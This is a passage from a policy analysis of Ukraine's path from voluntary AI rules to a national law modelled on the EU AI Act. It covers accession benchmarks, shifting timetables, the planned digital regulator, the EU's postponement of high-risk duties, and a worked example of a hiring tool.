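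*Tools for Adaptating Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem to Meet European Union Standards*, a Ukrainian legal article on the roadmap's six tools, proposes adding software for developers and courses on AI. The committee had already run a training course, with an opening lecture by Molchanovskyi, almost a year before any company signed the declaration.

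## From voluntary rules to a law modelled on the EU AI Act

### What the EU expects before Ukraine joins

The voluntary tools were meant to prepare companies for a binding law, and Ukraine started work on one in June 2026. Its talks on joining the EU largely determine what the law must contain. The EU AI Act will apply directly once Ukraine joins, so the Ukrainian law has to cover the years before that and prepare companies and officials for the change.

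To close a chapter of its EU accession talks, a candidate country must meet conditions called benchmarks. Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained the two that cover AI to parliament's digital committee on 30 June 2026. The first requires Ukraine to bring its laws into line with the EU's on many digital subjects, including telecoms, data, semiconductors and AI, so passing an AI law would not be enough. The second requires it to show that it has the institutions to enforce those laws, including fully independent regulators by the time it joins.

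Kachka thought Ukraine could realistically finish the talks in 2028 and join in 2030. If so, a law adopted in 2028 would be in force for about two years before the Act replaced most of it.

The European Commission also has to approve the text. Olha Krevska, a deputy minister at the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, told the same committee on 16 June that the Commission must assess the final version of each bill before it counts towards a benchmark. The ministry can send a bill to Brussels before parliament registers it, or between the two readings. The AI law is also one of many bills that need attention, since this chapter of the talks alone requires 23, 18 of them from the ministry.

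Krevska said the Commission had advised Ukraine not to copy the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's complex laws on online platforms, before accession. It wanted Ukraine to set up institutions that could apply them directly from the first day of membership, so the ministry paused its work on copying them. Krevska reported no such advice about the AI Act, which EU officials had wanted in national law when they met the ministry in 2024. But the advice on platforms suggests that the Commission may care at least as much about a capable regulator as about a faithful copy.

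### The steps of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect for Ukraine only after parliament ratifies it, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Security and transparency*. The convention sets principles for states to follow when they write their own laws, so it does not give companies detailed duties like those in the AI Act.

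That July the ministry launched a partnership with EU4Digital, an EU-backed programme, to bring Ukraine's rules into line with the AI Act. A series of workshops began on 7 October with more than 150 participants, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI regulation* (2025). They came from parliament, business, universities and public bodies, including the Ombudsman's office, the Ministry of Defence and the telecoms regulator.

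Ukraine also wanted a place on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Ukraine asks to join EU AI policy coordinating body* that Ukraine had asked to become a permanent observer and to take part in subgroups. It attended its first high-level meeting on 24 October. The title of the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) slightly overstates Ukraine's status, since an observer can join the discussions but is not a member. Still, Ukrainian officials can learn early how EU regulators interpret unclear parts of the Act, which is useful because Ukraine plans to copy it.

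In Kyiv, the ministry then presented a draft AI strategy it had written with Estonian experts (ERR News, *Ukraine unveils national AI strategy developed with Estonian experts*). A version of the draft, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, schedules voluntary tools for 2026–2028 and enforcement under a new law for 2028–2030. It also proposes a national system for classifying AI by risk, based on the EU AI Act but adapted to martial law and to what the state can afford.

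In June 2026 a working group on the bill held its first meeting at parliament's digital committee. The group has more than 100 members, including MPs, officials, NGOs, and Ukrainian and foreign experts, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). SUD.UA does not name them, so it is unclear whether Molchanovskyi is one. The members discussed the bill's concept and structure, the future regulator and how to prepare the industry, so their work was still at an early stage nearly three years after the roadmap.

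### How the timetable changed

The June announcement left the deadline for submitting the bill to the Cabinet unchanged at the last quarter of 2026. That deadline dates from a government plan of 9 May 2025, according to the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada. The ministry's draft plan for carrying out the AI strategy, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), repeats it and specifies December. Submission is only the first step, and the expected date of the law itself has moved much further.

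| Date of plan | Who set it out | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The ministry, in the roadmap | Two to three years of voluntary tools, with work on a law to begin in 2024 |
| After June 2024 | The ministry, in a chart on its website | Development of the law in 2023–2026 |
| May 2025 | The government | Bill to the Cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | The ministry | Self-regulation by 2027, legislation by 2030 |
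| June 2026 | The ministry | Preparation of a bill during 2026 |
| June 2026 | Krevska | Adoption of the law in January 2028 |
| June 2026 | Kachka | Law by December 2028, or sooner if possible |

Krevska and Kachka were both describing the programme the Cabinet approved in April 2026 for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law, and neither explained the eleven-month difference. Even January 2028 may be optimistic. Krevska said the ministry had planned its bills assuming that parliament would adopt a fast-track procedure for EU laws, with one reading instead of two. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then acting minister, warned the committee that some of the dates might have to move.

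The ministry says it is starting on the law mainly because the preparation has worked. It listed the sandbox, the companies' voluntary organisation and its published guidance, and said Ukraine was "ready for clear legislative rules", as quoted in dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. It also expects a law in line with the EU's to help Ukrainian developers enter foreign markets. These reasons explain why a law should follow the voluntary stage, but not why a working group first met in 2026 when work was due to begin in 2024. They also leave out the roadmap's other condition for a law, that existing protections for people's rights are no longer enough.

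EU accession probably explains more of the timing. Ukraine received the EU's conditions for this part of the talks in March 2026. The adaptation programme that followed in April required a separate AI law, so by June the ministry had much less choice about whether to write one.

### Who would enforce the law

The AI Act relies on national bodies to enforce most of its rules. A market surveillance authority checks products already on sale, and can demand a company's documents and order it to fix or withdraw a system. Another authority approves and monitors conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that inspect some high-risk products before sale. Each country also writes its own rules on penalties, within the Act's limits.

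Ukraine still has to decide who will do this work. The government prefers a single digital regulator, built out of the existing telecoms regulator, NKEK (its Ukrainian initials). The new body would also coordinate the rules on online platforms. Kachka said the EU requires neither a single body nor a separate regulator for each law, as long as the one in charge is independent enough. Krevska called AI's place in the new regulator debatable and left the decision to the working group. The ministry's draft plan, however, gives the regulator the job of market surveillance for AI.

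The regulator's independence matters more here because the ministry writing the law also runs some of the country's most widely used AI. The ministry launched an AI agent in the government's Diia app in May 2026, and about three million people used it in the first month to get official extracts and pay fines, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper. A regulator that depended on the ministry would find it awkward to investigate that system.

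The telecoms regulator also has little money to spare. It spent about 193 million hryvnias (roughly €4 million) in 2025, and most of its budget went on pay. According to Krevska, the Commission had already asked Ukraine in its 2025 progress report to ensure that the telecoms authorities had enough money and staff. In its draft strategy, the ministry concedes that an AI regulator would need its own budget and experts, but it expects the responsible bodies to fund the strategy from their existing allocations and other lawful sources.

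The bigger problem is that the draft plan sends the AI bill to the Cabinet in December 2026 but the bill on the single regulator, which would enforce it, only in June 2028. If parliament adopted the AI law in January 2028, as Krevska said the ministry had planned, it would do so five months before the regulator bill was due. Kachka's date of December 2028 would give parliament half a year to pass the regulator bill, and nobody could set up the new departments and train their staff until it had passed.

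At the June meeting, opposition MP Volodymyr Ariev asked why Ukraine did not create the regulator first, instead of merging several separate bodies later. An official replied that the government had chosen 2028 for the AI law because it needed time to create the institution, hire people and train them. That is a sensible reason for a late date, but it doesn't fit a plan in which the bill creating the regulator comes only in mid-2028. Unless the AI law allows a long transition period or gives the telecoms regulator some powers straight away, creating the regulator first makes more sense.

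Ukraine also lacks national technical standards for AI. Without them, according to the draft strategy, it cannot certify high-risk AI systems or assess whether they conform to the Act. The ministry wants at least ten standards, matching European ones, by December 2028. The draft plan has no separate entry for conformity assessment bodies, although the AI bill could provide for them.

Some sectors may get their own rules. Ukraine's health ministry has proposed risk-based requirements for medical AI and a ban on systems that pose an unacceptable risk, according to Yurliga's *Використання ШІ в медицині планують врегулювати на законодавчому рівні*.

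### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU was changing the Act while Ukraine was preparing to copy it. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The EU later agreed to postpone the high-risk duties until December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda reported in *Щось пішло не так*. The bans on the worst practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

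Supporters of the bottom-up approach can point to the delay as good evidence that waiting was wise. If Ukraine had copied the Act in 2024 with its original dates, a company selling only in Ukraine would have had to meet the high-risk duties 16 months before its competitors in Germany or Poland, and without finished standards. Stanislav Yukhymenko, an analyst at Ukraine's Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, argues that the EU's delay lets Ukraine adopt the rules "without haste". In European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026), he warns that strict rules introduced too early could stifle a young industry, while ignoring them would close off a huge market.

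Yukhymenko estimates that if 10–15% of Ukraine's AI companies build high-risk systems, complying with the Act could cost them tens of millions of euros in total over three to five years. Ukraine has a little over 240 AI companies, so that share would be about 24 to 36 companies. Even a total of €20 million would mean more than half a million euros each, which is a lot for a start-up. The 10–15% share is an assumption, and Yukhymenko expects most other companies to spend time on organisational and legal work rather than pay for certification.

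Critics of waiting can point out that the EU postponed the high-risk duties but did not abandon them. Ukraine's parliament could have passed a law early and tied its deadlines to the EU's, so that any EU delay would apply automatically. The postponement also did not affect the bans, which Ukraine could have adopted on their own. Nor was it a reason to delay setting up the regulator, which needs the same staff and training whichever date applies.

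On balance, the EU's delay supports Ukraine's decision not to copy the high-risk rules early, but not its slow progress on everything else. The decision was also partly lucky. Rumiantsev's white paper recommended learning from other countries' mistakes, but the ministry could not have known in 2023 that the EU would miss its deadline.

Viktoriia Podhorna, an MP on the digital committee, recalled one of the EU AI Act's main experts predicting that the EU would have to revise it every two years. Podhorna thought it would happen even sooner. She wanted Ukraine to make its changes at the same time as the EU, and perhaps to go further on job losses and disinformation. But her colleague Kira Rudyk called the Act too restrictive and asked whether the Commission still expected the same level of regulation from Ukraine.

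Kachka replied that Ukraine had to meet the EU's requirements as fully as possible, ideally 100%, and had received no clear signal to do less. He expected the simplification drive to replace some rules with others, because existing rules are hard to give up. He advised building the Ukrainian law on the Act's underlying principles, such as fundamental rights and fair competition. Ukraine's model could then differ in its details, he said, as long as it was compatible with the EU's.

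A law written this way would need to be amended less often when the EU changed a detail. But the Commission will compare it with the EU's actual provisions, and companies need to know exactly which documents to keep. A workable compromise would be to put the bans, the main duties and the regulator's powers in the law itself, and leave deadlines and technical requirements to secondary rules that the government can change quickly.

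### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a small firm in Lviv makes software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and gives employers a ranked list.

If the firm sells the tool only in Ukraine, no binding AI-specific rules currently apply to it. Under general laws, the employer and the firm must still have a legal basis for using applicants' data and keep it secure, and an employer may not reject people because of their sex or disability, for example. But nobody has to test the ranking for bias before using it.

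Ukraine has not finished updating its data law either. The Research Service notes that parliament has passed a bill based on the EU's data protection regulation only at first reading. The AI Act was written to apply alongside those data rules, so a faithful copy of it would still leave gaps until parliament adopts the data bill.

Now suppose the firm sells the tool to an employer in Germany, where it counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some hiring tools that do narrow clerical tasks, such as converting CVs into a standard format, but never one that profiles people. From December 2027 under the new timetable, the firm would have to:

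- set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and a quality management system;
- check that its training data is relevant and representative, and look for bias;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for employers;
- build in automatic logs and a way for a person to oversee or override the ranking;
- test the tool's accuracy and security;
- carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and add the CE mark;
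- register the tool in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU;
- monitor the tool after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents, including unlawful discrimination.

For hiring software, the firm does the conformity assessment without an outside body. A version on the EU market before the deadline is exempt from these duties until the firm significantly changes its design. This gives the firm a reason to launch early and less reason to improve the tool afterwards.

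The German employer must also put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and staff representatives that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the part the tool played in a decision that seriously affected her. The firm could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. Small companies face the lower of the two limits, so one with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000.

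In the third case, the firm sells only in Ukraine, under a Ukrainian law that copies the Act. Almost the whole list would apply, with a Ukrainian declaration, mark and register in place of the EU's. The firm would answer to the Ukrainian regulator and would not need a representative in the EU. The shortage of conformity assessment bodies would not delay the firm, because it could assess its own product. The shortage could, however, delay the maker of an AI medical device.

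The law would add relatively little cost for a firm that already exports to the EU, since most of the testing and paperwork would serve both markets. A firm that sells only in Ukraine would bear the full cost for the first time. If it later decided to export to the EU, it would already have done most of the work, but it couldn't rely on Ukrainian approval alone until Ukraine joins the EU or agrees on mutual recognition.

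Job applicants in Ukraine would see the biggest change. An applicant ranked by an AI tool would have a right to an explanation, and logs that could show how the tool had ranked her. But if the employer refused to explain or the firm had kept no logs, she would need a regulator with enough staff to take up her complaint.
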